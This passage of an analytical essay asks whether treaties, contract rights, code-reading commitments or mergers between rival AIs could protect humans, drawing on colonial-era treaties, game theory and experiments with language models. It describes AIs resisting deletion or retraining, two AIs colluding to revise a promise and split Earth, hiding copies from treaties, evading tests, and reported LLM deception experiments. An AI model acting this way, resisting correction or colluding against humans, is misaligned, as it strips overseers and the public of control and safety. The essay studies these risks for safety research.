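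### Signing without an enforcer

China and Ukraine both signed the agreements meant to protect them. In 1922 China signed the Nine-Power Treaty with eight other countries, including Japan. Under Article 1 (UK Treaty Series, 1925), the other eight agreed to respect China's sovereignty, independence and territory. Eight powers had already signed a similar resolution at the same conference. According to the Directory and Chronicle (1927), China did not sign that resolution because it considered signing a document about itself unfitting.

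Article VII of the Nine-Power Treaty required only "full and frank communication" between the powers concerned when the treaty seemed to apply to a situation, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and began a full-scale war against China in 1937. None of the other signatories used force to stop Japan until it attacked some of them in 1941.

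Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain on 5 December 1994. According to Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum*, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In exchange, the other three promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, to turn to the United Nations if Ukraine suffered aggression, and to consult. Euromaidan Press (2014) argues that the political and economic assurances mattered most to Ukraine's leaders but did little more than repeat what the UN Charter and an earlier European agreement already required.

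Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, but they had not promised to fight and did not. Ukraine registered the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession* (1994) with the United Nations in October 2014, almost twenty years after signing it and some months after losing Crimea.

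Signing gave China and Ukraine only a right to complain and ask for talks, whereas Belgium's guarantee had at least given it an army to call on. Ukraine also gave up its weapons early, in return for restraint that others would have to show for decades. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine may never have been able to use those weapons, but they were the main reason the other three negotiated with it at all. Humans would be making a similar exchange if they gave up control of computer chips or an off-switch in return for an AI's assurances.

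### The law on those who did not sign

Articles 34 to 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980) contain the main rules of international law for countries that benefit from a treaty without being parties to it. They do not apply to treaties made before the convention, but they show what position Hawaii or Siam would be in under a similar promise today.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. The state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and it accepts expressly in writing (Article 35). It gains a right if the parties intend to give it one and it assents, but the law presumes assent until there is some sign to the contrary, so a state can acquire a right by doing nothing (Article 36).

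Under Article 37, the parties cannot cancel or alter an outside state's obligation without that state's consent, unless everyone had agreed otherwise. Rights are less secure, because the parties can revoke one without the outside state's consent unless it is established that they meant to require that consent.

Siam would have had a poor case. Britain and France made their 1896 promise "to one another", and either could release the other from it, so there is little sign that they meant to give Siam a permanent right. Hawaii's case would have been somewhat better, because Britain and France promised "never" to take possession. But they made that promise reciprocally too, and a lawyer for either could have argued that the two of them were free to cancel it.

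The treaty could remove most of this doubt by stating, in one sentence, that a named country has a right to its protection and that nobody may change that protection without the country's consent. Rival AIs could copy the sentence into an agreement about Earth, naming a human institution whose consent they would need. With that provision, they could not later claim that humans had only happened to benefit.

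The sentence would not have the backing of the Vienna Convention, however, because the convention covers only treaties between states, and the only outsiders it protects are other states. It would not cover an agreement between two AIs or protect individual people. If the United States and China signed a treaty on behalf of AIs they controlled, the convention would apply to the two governments, and other countries could gain rights under the treaty. Individuals would still depend on some government to assert those rights. No court could make a superintelligence obey, just as no court could have stopped the German army in 1914.

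### Humans who are not at the table

The people outside these negotiations sometimes got something they valued. Siam's central valley, which was inhabited and valuable, stayed Siamese. But the boundary followed British trade. AIs concerned mainly with each other might similarly protect mines, ports, power stations and chip factories but not homes or savings. Human holdings beyond Earth could be treated like the Malay states, which Salisbury said he respected but Britain took thirteen years later.

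A rival could also get around a promise without conquest, by getting a local government's consent. The Hawaiian government of 1898 wanted annexation, but property owners, many of them American, had set it up under rules that kept most Native Hawaiians from voting. Siam's government agreed to the cessions of 1907 and 1909 from a weak position. An AI that had promised to stay off Earth unless humans invited it might find a human government willing to invite it, or help one into power. A human veto would be safer if no single government or small committee could waive it.

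The weaker countries also had ways to influence the outcome. Hawaii used the prospect of American annexation to make France back down. In 1894 the British envoy in Bangkok reported rumours that a Siamese prince was negotiating for a French protectorate. London suspected that Siamese officials had been feeding him alarming stories, but the report still worried Kimberley enough that he rethought British policy and decided to press for a joint guarantee. Humans could try the same tactic with rival AIs as long as they controlled something that the AIs did not want each other to have.

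These cases are a small and favourable selection. In the same decades European powers were dividing up most of Africa, usually by similar agreements. Hansard's *HC Deb 13 February 1896 vol 37 c237* records that when a member of parliament asked about the form of the Siam declaration, the minister replied that it was as binding as a convention and followed the precedent of an 1890 agreement about African territories. In 1890 Britain had accepted a French protectorate over Madagascar, and France had accepted a British one over Zanzibar. France annexed Madagascar in 1896. The 1904 document that renewed the promise about central Siam also withdrew a British protest about the tariff France had imposed in Madagascar. An observer who knew only that two empires had signed a declaration about a weaker country should not have expected that country to survive.

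States also had reasons for restraint that AIs may lack. Kimberley thought a protectorate over Siam would require a considerable military force. British merchants needed Siamese people to trade with, and they could profit from the country without Britain owning it. A superintelligence might be able to take a country easily and might have little use for its inhabitants. Britain and France also remained great powers throughout the period, so each could expect the other to be able to respond to a breach ten years later, whereas rival AIs might overtake one another in months.

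It is also unclear whether AIs would change their minds as often as governments do. Three men ran British policy towards Siam between 1892 and 1896, and when the last of them took over, the area Britain was willing to guarantee shrank from the whole kingdom to one valley. An AI whose goals stayed fixed would have no successor who cared less about an old promise, but it would also have none who could correct an omission in the original terms.

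## Contracts and property rights between humans and AIs

A tenant can hold a far richer bank to a contract because both answer to a court. China and Ukraine had no such court to enforce their agreements with stronger powers. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes bringing AIs under ordinary private law, so that humans and AIs could make enforceable contracts with each other. Salib teaches law at the University of Houston, and Goldstein is the philosopher who suggested a state for AIs in Antarctica.

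One proposal would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights. The purpose is to keep humans safe, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or can suffer.

### The game under present law

Today an AI belongs to the company that made it, which may copy, retrain or delete it. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has reason to replace the first, and an AI that understands this has reason to resist. Police and governments would take the company's side, so the AI could end up in conflict with everyone. A limited attack makes little sense for either side, because the other would recover and retaliate.

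Salib and Goldstein therefore let each side either attack the other, which means trying to disempower it permanently, or ignore it. The table lists humans' payoff first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the AIs. If AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for AIs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to delete them.

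### Why a right to be left alone is not enough

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted or badly harmed. Humans would still make AIs work for them but would treat them somewhat better. Suppose this means humans give up 1,500 of the 5,000 they could get from an AI that doesn't resist. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI.

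This arrangement is stable only if humans give up between 1,000 and 2,000. If the 5,000 were 3,999, no amount would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need to keep more than 3,000. Humans also lose exactly what the AIs gain from the promise. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to doubt that humans would keep honouring it, especially if humans saw an advantage in attacking early and feared that AIs were becoming stronger.

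A promise by AIs to leave Earth alone would give humans the same kind of right, with the roles reversed. Humans would be protected, and the AIs would give up their claims to Earth and get nothing in return. The reasons to doubt humans' promises to AIs are therefore also reasons to doubt this promise by AIs.

The two sides also couldn't prevent a war just by signing a contract not to fight. Even if the courts were fair, nobody would be able to sue a side that broke the contract and won, and no court would be left to hear the case.

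### How repeated trade would change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein's solution starts with an ordinary sale. If neither buyer nor seller performs, each gets a payoff of 1. If both perform, each gets 3. Without contract law, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so the two will probably not trade. With contract law, a court makes the buyer pay damages that leave each of them with 2. Since performing brings 3, both perform.

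An AI might buy computing power from humans in this way and pay with a new vaccine. A dispute over one such deal is small enough for an ordinary court to settle, and the parties can go on trading indefinitely, whereas either side can attack only once. At 3 a round, trade brings in 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. The game then looks like this:

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
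|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Each side now does best to trade if it expects the other to trade. If it expects an attack, it still does best to attack. How confident would an AI have to be? Let V be the total value of a future of trade, and p the chance that humans will go on trading. Trade is the better choice when

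pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

With V at 5,001, the AI would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that humans would cooperate. At 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds, it would have to be more than 50 per cent sure, and at 10,000 about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think both sides would naturally settle on trade because it is worth so much more. They also recommend granting AIs the rights early, while humans could still dominate them without doing so, because humans would then be giving something up, which would make the grant a believable sign of their intentions.

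They cite research on humans that supports the idea that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in either case could have replaced the other's work with copies of itself.

### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

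Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than immediate ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade wins. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. An AI that discounts by more than 0.06 per cent a round will prefer to attack however long trade could last. If there is one round a week, the limit is about 3 per cent a year. A risk that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect as impatience, and a chance of 1 in 1,667 per round is enough. With several AIs about, one reason could be that a rival starts selling what humans used to sell.

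The model also assumes that an attacker loses everything it has earned from trade. In the three-round version in the appendix, trading brings 4 a round, or 12 in all, and a successful attack in any round leaves the attacker with 10 in total. But an AI that had bought a warehouse full of chips would still have them after attacking the sellers. If it kept its earlier gains, it could trade for two rounds, attack in the third and finish with 18.

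Only future trade would then deter the AI from attacking, so at least 1,667 rounds would always have to remain. An AI that foresaw humans becoming useless would have reason to attack before that happened. Humans who foresaw the same thing would have reason to attack even earlier, which is the commitment problem again.

Whether the parties keep a contract also depends on how reliably courts catch cheating. In the sale, performing brings 3, while cheating brings 5 if it goes uncaught and 2 if a court catches it. Cheating is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of being caught is below two in three. An AI that could hide its money, or move copies of itself to another country, might easily keep the chance below that level.

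### Whether humans would have anything to sell

At first humans would own nearly all the land, power stations and computers, and AIs might prefer buying these to damaging them in a war. But this would keep the peace only until AIs had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace would then last only if human labour remained valuable.

Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, and whether that helps depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not run on chips. An AI short of energy would be in the position Yudkowsky describes, and might seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That solution seems less likely to last with rival AIs, since each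 might keep expanding until energy was scarce again.

Like Goldstein's analysis of war, the model is meant for AIs with roughly human-level power, which he and Salib call moderate. They write that if the first AIs are high-power, meaning they could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, "We are dead either way." Rival AIs that were each far stronger than humanity would mostly be high-power. The model also treats AIs as a single player, so it does not directly show what several of them would do.

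Contract rights could help a moderate-power AI become a high-power one, because it could spend its earnings on research or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Fines would depend on how much closer an offence had brought the AI to being ungovernable, even if the offence had not yet harmed anyone. Humans could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI that attacked would lose something it valued. Humans would have to put all these measures in place while they could still enforce them.

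Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). This is a serious problem as long as companies control their AIs. A company could assign its riskiest business to an AI with few assets, and the victims could sue the AI but recover little. The objection is weaker for an AI that no human controls. Salib and Goldstein argue that such an AI would need property of its own before a fine could deter it.

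### Would AIs apply their own law to humans?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that AIs could have reason to respect human property even if humans have nothing to sell. AIs with different goals would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law protected human property, an AI that robbed humans would weaken a system it relied on. Hanson compares humans in this future to people choosing a country to retire to. Such retirees won't be working there, so they mostly need the inhabitants to be law-abiding enough to respect their savings.

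Kokotajlo replies that European powers fought one another constantly and still divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves fairly peacefully. He imagines a Native American who reasons as Hanson does and expects the laws that keep the peace among Europeans to protect his people too, once they have registered as a nation and signed treaties. The man is disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo thinks AIs might likewise compete furiously, and even fight, and still exclude humans from whatever deal they reached.

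*Carving up the future* gives the example of the treaty that Spain and Portugal negotiated within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. The treaty divided the non-Christian world between them. Although they had no maps of the new lands, they excluded any territory that a Christian monarch ruled. They therefore respected property in land, but only for members of a group, and they could easily tell who belonged. AIs could distinguish themselves from humans at least as easily.

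Hanson and Kokotajlo both expect AIs to have rules, but disagree about whom the rules would cover. That would depend partly on how far the property of humans and AIs was mixed together. European governments could ignore a chief's claim to his land without casting doubt on anyone's title to a house in Paris. But AIs would have bought most of their first property from humans, and human savers might own shares in the companies AIs ran. If human titles were worthless, those purchases would be doubtful too. The AIs could avoid this problem by agreeing to recognise everything they had bought before a certain date and nothing that humans still held. That would be harder if they were still trading with humans every day.

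Weaker AIs might also want human property protected. If the strongest AIs took it because they could, weaker AIs would have reason to fear they were next. Workers today may respect pensions partly because they expect to retire. No AI expects to become human, but it may well expect newer systems to overtake it. The faster AIs overtake one another, the more of them have reason to want a rule that protects the weak. A few AIs with secure positions at the top would have much less reason.

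The best evidence for Hanson's view would be a case in which a human sued a powerful AI, in a court that AIs used for their own disputes, and recovered property the AI wanted to keep. Ideally, the human would be of no use to the AI. Years of AIs paying their human suppliers on time would be weaker evidence, because useful suppliers get paid anyway. Humans could also keep some of their property and lose some. Siam signed treaties with European powers and kept a legation in London, and it saved its central valley but lost its outer provinces.

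### Losing holdings without seizure

Hanson's argument is about theft. But AIs would want laws that let them buy, sell, lend and compete, and humans could lose most of what they own under those laws even if everyone obeyed them.

The simplest way for an AI to acquire human land is to buy it. If an AI offers a farmer ten times what his land could earn from crops, he will probably sell, and so will his neighbours. The sellers are all better off, but people who rented homes in the district or worked on the farms had no part in the sales, and they may have to leave.

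People who refuse to sell their property still have to pay prices that AIs help to set. Someone who spends 30 out of an income of 100 on food, housing and energy would need 120 for the same things if AIs bid those prices up fourfold. Property taxes can make this worse for owners. A 1 per cent annual tax on a $500,000 house is $5,000, but if demand from AIs for the land raises the property's value to $20 million, the tax rises to $200,000.

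Humans can also lose influence while getting richer. Suppose they own 99 per cent of all wealth, growing at 5 per cent a year, and AIs own the remaining 1 per cent, growing at 50 per cent. AIs will own more than half after 13 years and about 99 per cent after 26. By then humans will have more than three times the wealth they started with, but far less influence over anything money can affect, including the law.

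Finally, the law may change. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander argues that rivalry between AI companies might keep ordinary politics going. In a stalemate, no company could gather enough powerful allies to overthrow the government, and people would go on voting. Voters might then tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats until the largest fortunes grew more slowly than the economy, which would eventually make everyone equal. He finds this pretty likely. Large owners would lose most of their relative wealth, but other humans would benefit.

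Taxation would be a more worrying threat to human property if AIs had enough votes to control it. Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should have political rights. They point out that governments seldom tax foreign companies or immigrants so heavily that their property rights become trivial, although neither group can vote, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. That gives human voters a reason not to tax away the property of useful AIs, but it would give AIs no reason to show the same restraint towards humans who had stopped being useful.

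### Tradable claims to galaxies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario depicting the slowdown that the group recommended in July 2026. In it, superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after people have learned how to make it trustworthy. It is the most detailed attempt so far to describe what humans would own afterwards.

The plan in Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) includes a yearly dividend for everyone, to protect people from rising prices and from being left behind. The dividend is tied to the production of computing power, so it would grow with the AI economy, whereas a fixed sum would soon be a trivial share of it. Payments would start at $25,000 in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for the falling prices of most other goods.

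An epilogue and a supplement on space governance divide up the universe by giving people claims to resources in space, which they may sell. Since buyers can pay with assets on Earth, those who were already rich end up with a great deal of space, and the epilogue allows for a permanent underclass that would be wealthy by 2026 standards. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell. Alexander writes that the team moved this material out of the main text because they feared that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

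One critic of the epilogue compares it to voucher privatisation in Russia after the Soviet collapse. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The critic would forbid people to sell their claims, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years, much as American law stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits. The critic also suggests distributing only the space within 1,000 light-years now and the rest in later rounds. A reader objected that people could then clone themselves to collect more shares, and the critic answered that a person and their clones could count as one.

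The comparison with Russia is only partly fair. Many Russians sold because they were poor and had little idea what the shares were worth. People with $1.6 million a year and excellent AI advisers would have neither problem, but someone who wanted an ordinary life on Earth might still see no use for a galaxy and sell it for very little. One rough estimate, which assumes that all the galaxies on offer are worth as much as all existing assets, puts the price of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way at about $25,000. According to the same source, if galaxies sold for much less than that, whoever was in power a thousand years later might declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes.

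A ban on sales might make more sense for land on Earth than for galaxies, since people already live on the land and could not easily replace it. The ban would stop AIs from buying the planet piece by piece, but not from outgrowing the landowners or changing the tax on land. It would also remove from the market what AIs might most want to buy from humans. In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade keeps AIs from attacking, so humans who refused to sell anything important would need another way to make peace worthwhile for AIs.

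Someone would also have to enforce the claims. The supplement suggests that every probe leaving for another star might carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would prevent the new colony from sending out probes to take resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. News that someone had conquered a galaxy could take millions of years to reach the neighbours, so the enforcer would have to be there already and be stronger than anyone in the colony. It could also enforce contracts between distant owners at their request. The paper would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules, and it admits that a shared bug would put every colony at risk. Even a perfect nightwatchman would protect owners only from seizure, so if an owner sold a galaxy for far too little,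 it would enforce the buyer's claim.

### Whether property would survive at all

All these schemes assume that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules this assumption. The essay says that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and perhaps Scott Alexander believe people will soon be able to exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, and it attributes this belief to "a huge lack of imagination for the future".

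In some replies to *On Owning Galaxies*, participants discussed whether a human could end the present system. One had listened to people working out how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might secretly reprogram ChatGPT to obey only him. They found it hard to do without the rest of the company finding out, and Altman would have to be megalomaniac enough to risk prison when he could become a trillionaire instead. Another answered that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to important posts, and that Altman's staff might go along with such a plan.

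The reply about Stalin seems right that a takeover need not be secret. The argument about prison is even weaker for AIs, because a misaligned AI might not mind prison and might be impossible to imprison. A trillion dollars would tempt it to obey the law only if that was still the best way to get what it wanted. Shareholders would also struggle to know when to object. Stalin already had authority over many of the appointments he made, and by the time his rivals understood how he was using it, he had the votes to expel them from the party.

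## Whether AIs could bind themselves better than states can

Courts and guarantors can protect a weaker party only if they can punish the stronger one, and nobody may be able to punish a superintelligence. AIs might be able to bind themselves instead. A government cannot show its rivals how it will make decisions in ten years, because its leaders will change and nobody can read their minds. An AI's decisions come from a program, which another AI might be able to read. Two AIs might also build a third whose only purpose is to carry out their agreement.

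### Programs that read each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the basic idea in 2004, using the prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses payoffs of 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the ordinary game, both defect and get 1.

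Now suppose each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

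Fearon's gunslingers could not do this, because a man who plans to shoot looks the same as one who doesn't until he draws, whereas a program that would take the 5 looks different from the start. But the players need not choose the cooperative pair, and two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

Requiring identical code is a fragile test because one extra space would make the programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and instead study programs that simulate each other. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, but two of them could simulate each other forever. An earlier design by Oesterheld avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise copying what the simulated opponent does, so the chain of simulations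 eventually ends.

Programs can also base their decisions on proofs about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that defects unless it finds a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the length limit is generous enough, two copies of this program both find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this possible even though each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will. Nobody can exploit the program, because it never cooperates without a proof.

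### Merging instead of trading

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, suggested in 2008 that AIs might not need to make promises to each other. In *trade or merge?*, he compares them to two companies that could gain by cooperating. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but keep losing money to managers who pursue their own interests.

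AIs could merge without that last drawback. They would build a new AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer everything they own to it. Each would only have to check the new AI while they were building it. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

A merger would also deal with the commitment problem that shifting power creates. If two AIs have handed everything to a successor that gives their goals equal weight, neither is left to grow stronger than the other. The closest equivalent for states is probably a federation, but its members keep their own aims and sometimes try to leave.

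Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai observed that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an irrational one. For example, two AIs might want to use the same indivisible thing in incompatible ways, and each might accept a fair coin toss to settle it. Under standard decision theory, an agent never prefers a toss to both of its possible outcomes. A rational successor would therefore skip the toss and pick the outcome it rated higher, and the AI that expected to lose would not agree to build it.

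Dai later used the idea to challenge Hanson's hope that AIs would respect human property because they would need law among themselves. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace, so humans could not rely on it for protection.

### Knowing what the other AI will run

An AI is much harder to read than a ten-line program. The essay *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* compares AIs inspecting each other to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans, because a neural network's goals are not written down in readable form. Dai replied there that AIs could still negotiate a compromise and build a successor based on it. The closest human equivalent he could think of was raising children together. He also expects AIs with simple goals to merge more easily, which is bad for humans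 and for any AI that shares their complicated values.

An AI that could read another's code perfectly would still need to know that the other AI was really running that code and would not change it afterwards. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists incomplete inspection and later modification among the main weaknesses of commitment through code.

Copying creates a problem that states do not have. An AI could place one copy of itself under a treaty and store another in a secret data centre. The second copy would have made no promise, even if the first kept its own. Successors create a similar problem. An AI that has sincerely bound itself never to take Earth might design a better AI without that restriction, so the promise would have to cover everything that either side builds.

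Duclaux and colleagues suppose that each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that the equilibrium outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. Testing an AI's behaviour has the same weakness if the AI can tell when it is being tested.

In simulations with eight simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that partial information about an opponent could be enough for cooperation. They varied how much a signal reduced each program's uncertainty about which opponent it faced, and how confident the program had to be that its opponent deserved cooperation. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47 per cent of their uncertainty. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated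 population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed the signal to remove 14 per cent of their uncertainty, or 7 per cent if it compared the text of the code rather than its behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed the signal to remove all of their uncertainty.

The exact percentages depend on these toy programs. But an AI that could lose a war by trusting wrongly would presumably want to be very confident before it trusted a rival. If real thresholds are about as sharp, a slight loss of transparency could end an agreement that had looked secure.

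### Experiments with language models

People had little success with open-code games before language models could play them. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three entries ignored the code and played at random.

Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' class names and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code.

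They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code. After a pair had played ten rounds, the models saw the opposing program and wrote new ones, a cycle that happened ten times in each run. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped.

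The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first round, and after that the models mostly responded by rewriting their own programs between rounds. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated evolution, with higher-scoring types becoming more common, the prisoner's dilemma had stable populations of honest players and of deceivers. In a more complex game, where players could collect coins at each other's expense, plain score-maximisers displaced both. Access to each other's code made cooperation possible, but players did not usually cooperate.

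Enforcement had a larger effect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but individuals gain from defecting. With no mechanism to support cooperation, the models achieved about 7 per cent of the possible gain. They achieved 59 per cent when they played repeatedly with the same partner, about 70 per cent when they could delegate their moves to a mediator whose rules they knew in advance, and 80 per cent with contracts that made players pay each other for particular moves. The mediator is the closest thing in these experiments to an enforcer AI. But the experimenters guaranteed that mediators and contracts worked as described, so the models had no reason to doubt them.

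*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared promises with contracts in a board game where the players, six AI models, often needed each other's chips to reach a goal. Players broke 32 per cent of their promises to supply chips for a partner's later moves. The averages for individual models ranged from 1 to 94 per cent. When software carried out contracts automatically, the players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

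On boards where only one player needed help, these contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may have failed to see how to exploit their position, so the result may not be reassuring for humans. When players negotiated over points instead of moves, 39 per cent of the unequal boards ended with only one player receiving anything from the other. The players also could not renegotiate a signed contract, a protection that an agreement between AIs about Earth would probably lack.

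### When both AIs want to change the deal

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two AIs have promised each other to leave Earth alone. Taking Earth is worth 1 to either of them. If one of them takes it, there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will notice and impose a punishment that costs the offender 100. Seizing Earth alone is then worth

1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.

Neither AI will do it, and the threat would still be enough if the chance of detection fell to 2 per cent.

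One AI then proposes that they take Earth together and split it, so that each gains 0.5. Each knows what the other is doing, but neither punishes the other because both are taking part, and no other AI could punish them. Raising the punishment to 1,000 or making detection certain would not prevent this.

Program equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one program while the other stays the same, so it allows two AIs to abandon a promise together. If their matching programs keep them off Earth, they can switch to matching programs under which each takes half of it. Both pairs are in equilibrium, and the AIs prefer the second. Reading each other's code makes the change safer for them, because each can inspect the other's new program before switching. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that joint changes by several players are central to a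 separate field, cooperative game theory. In that field's terms, the promise to leave Earth alone is unstable because a coalition of the two AIs can do better without anyone else's help.

Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never all prefer to replace it with another available agreement. Much of the research on this idea, which dates from the late 1980s, is about punishment. Carrying out a punishment often hurts both sides, so after a breach they may both prefer to forgive it, and a player who foresees this is not deterred.

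That weakens even the promise's protection against a lone offender. Suppose an AI seizes Earth, is caught, and offers its rival half in return for peace. If punishing would cost the rival anything, it does better to accept. Seizing Earth alone is now worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,

instead of −89. The rival needs a punishment that it would gain from carrying out. A fine of 2, which the offender pays to the rival, would make seizing Earth worth 1 − 0.9 × 2, or −0.8. But a fine would not stop the two AIs from taking Earth together, because neither would ever collect it.

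The original promise is not renegotiation-proof if the two AIs can change it by themselves. It would be if changes also needed the consent of humans, who stand to lose nearly everything if the AIs split Earth.

### What could block a joint revision

A human veto is the obvious remedy, but something outside the AIs' control would have to enforce it. If the veto existed only in their programs, the two AIs could delete it together and then make the revision.

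Humans could do this themselves if they could inflict a loss of more than 0.5 on each AI. That is a two-hundredth of what the AIs can inflict on each other in the example, so humans would not need to be nearly as powerful as the AIs. The loss would have to be larger if the AIs doubted the threat. If they thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that humans would carry it out, the loss would have to exceed 5.

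The AIs could also adjust their shares. If humans could inflict a loss of 0.6 on one AI and 0.3 on the other, the first could take 65 per cent of Earth and the second 35 per cent, and each would still gain 0.05. Humans would therefore need to threaten losses that add up to more than Earth is worth to the AIs. This might be feasible once the AIs had most of their industry elsewhere. The means of carrying out the threat would also have to survive the seizure, and the AIs would have reason to disable it first.

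A third AI would not help if it were as indifferent to humans as the other two, since each could take a third of Earth. An AI that cared about humans might refuse to join them. The other two could offer it resources in space worth as much as everything they gained from Earth, so it would have to value humans' possession of Earth at more than that. It would also have to be strong enough for its refusal to matter. The hope Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein place in coalitions depends on such AIs existing.

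An experiment by Glass gives some idea of when protectors do well. He wrote nine strategies in plain English, and a language model decided how each would treat the others. In each encounter, one player had all the power. After reading the other player's strategy, it could either share 60 units equally or keep them all. One strategy, called Chivalry, treated each opponent as that opponent would treat a player that always shared, so it punished players that exploited the defenceless. A rival strategy punished the defenceless, on the grounds that their generosity kept exploiters going.

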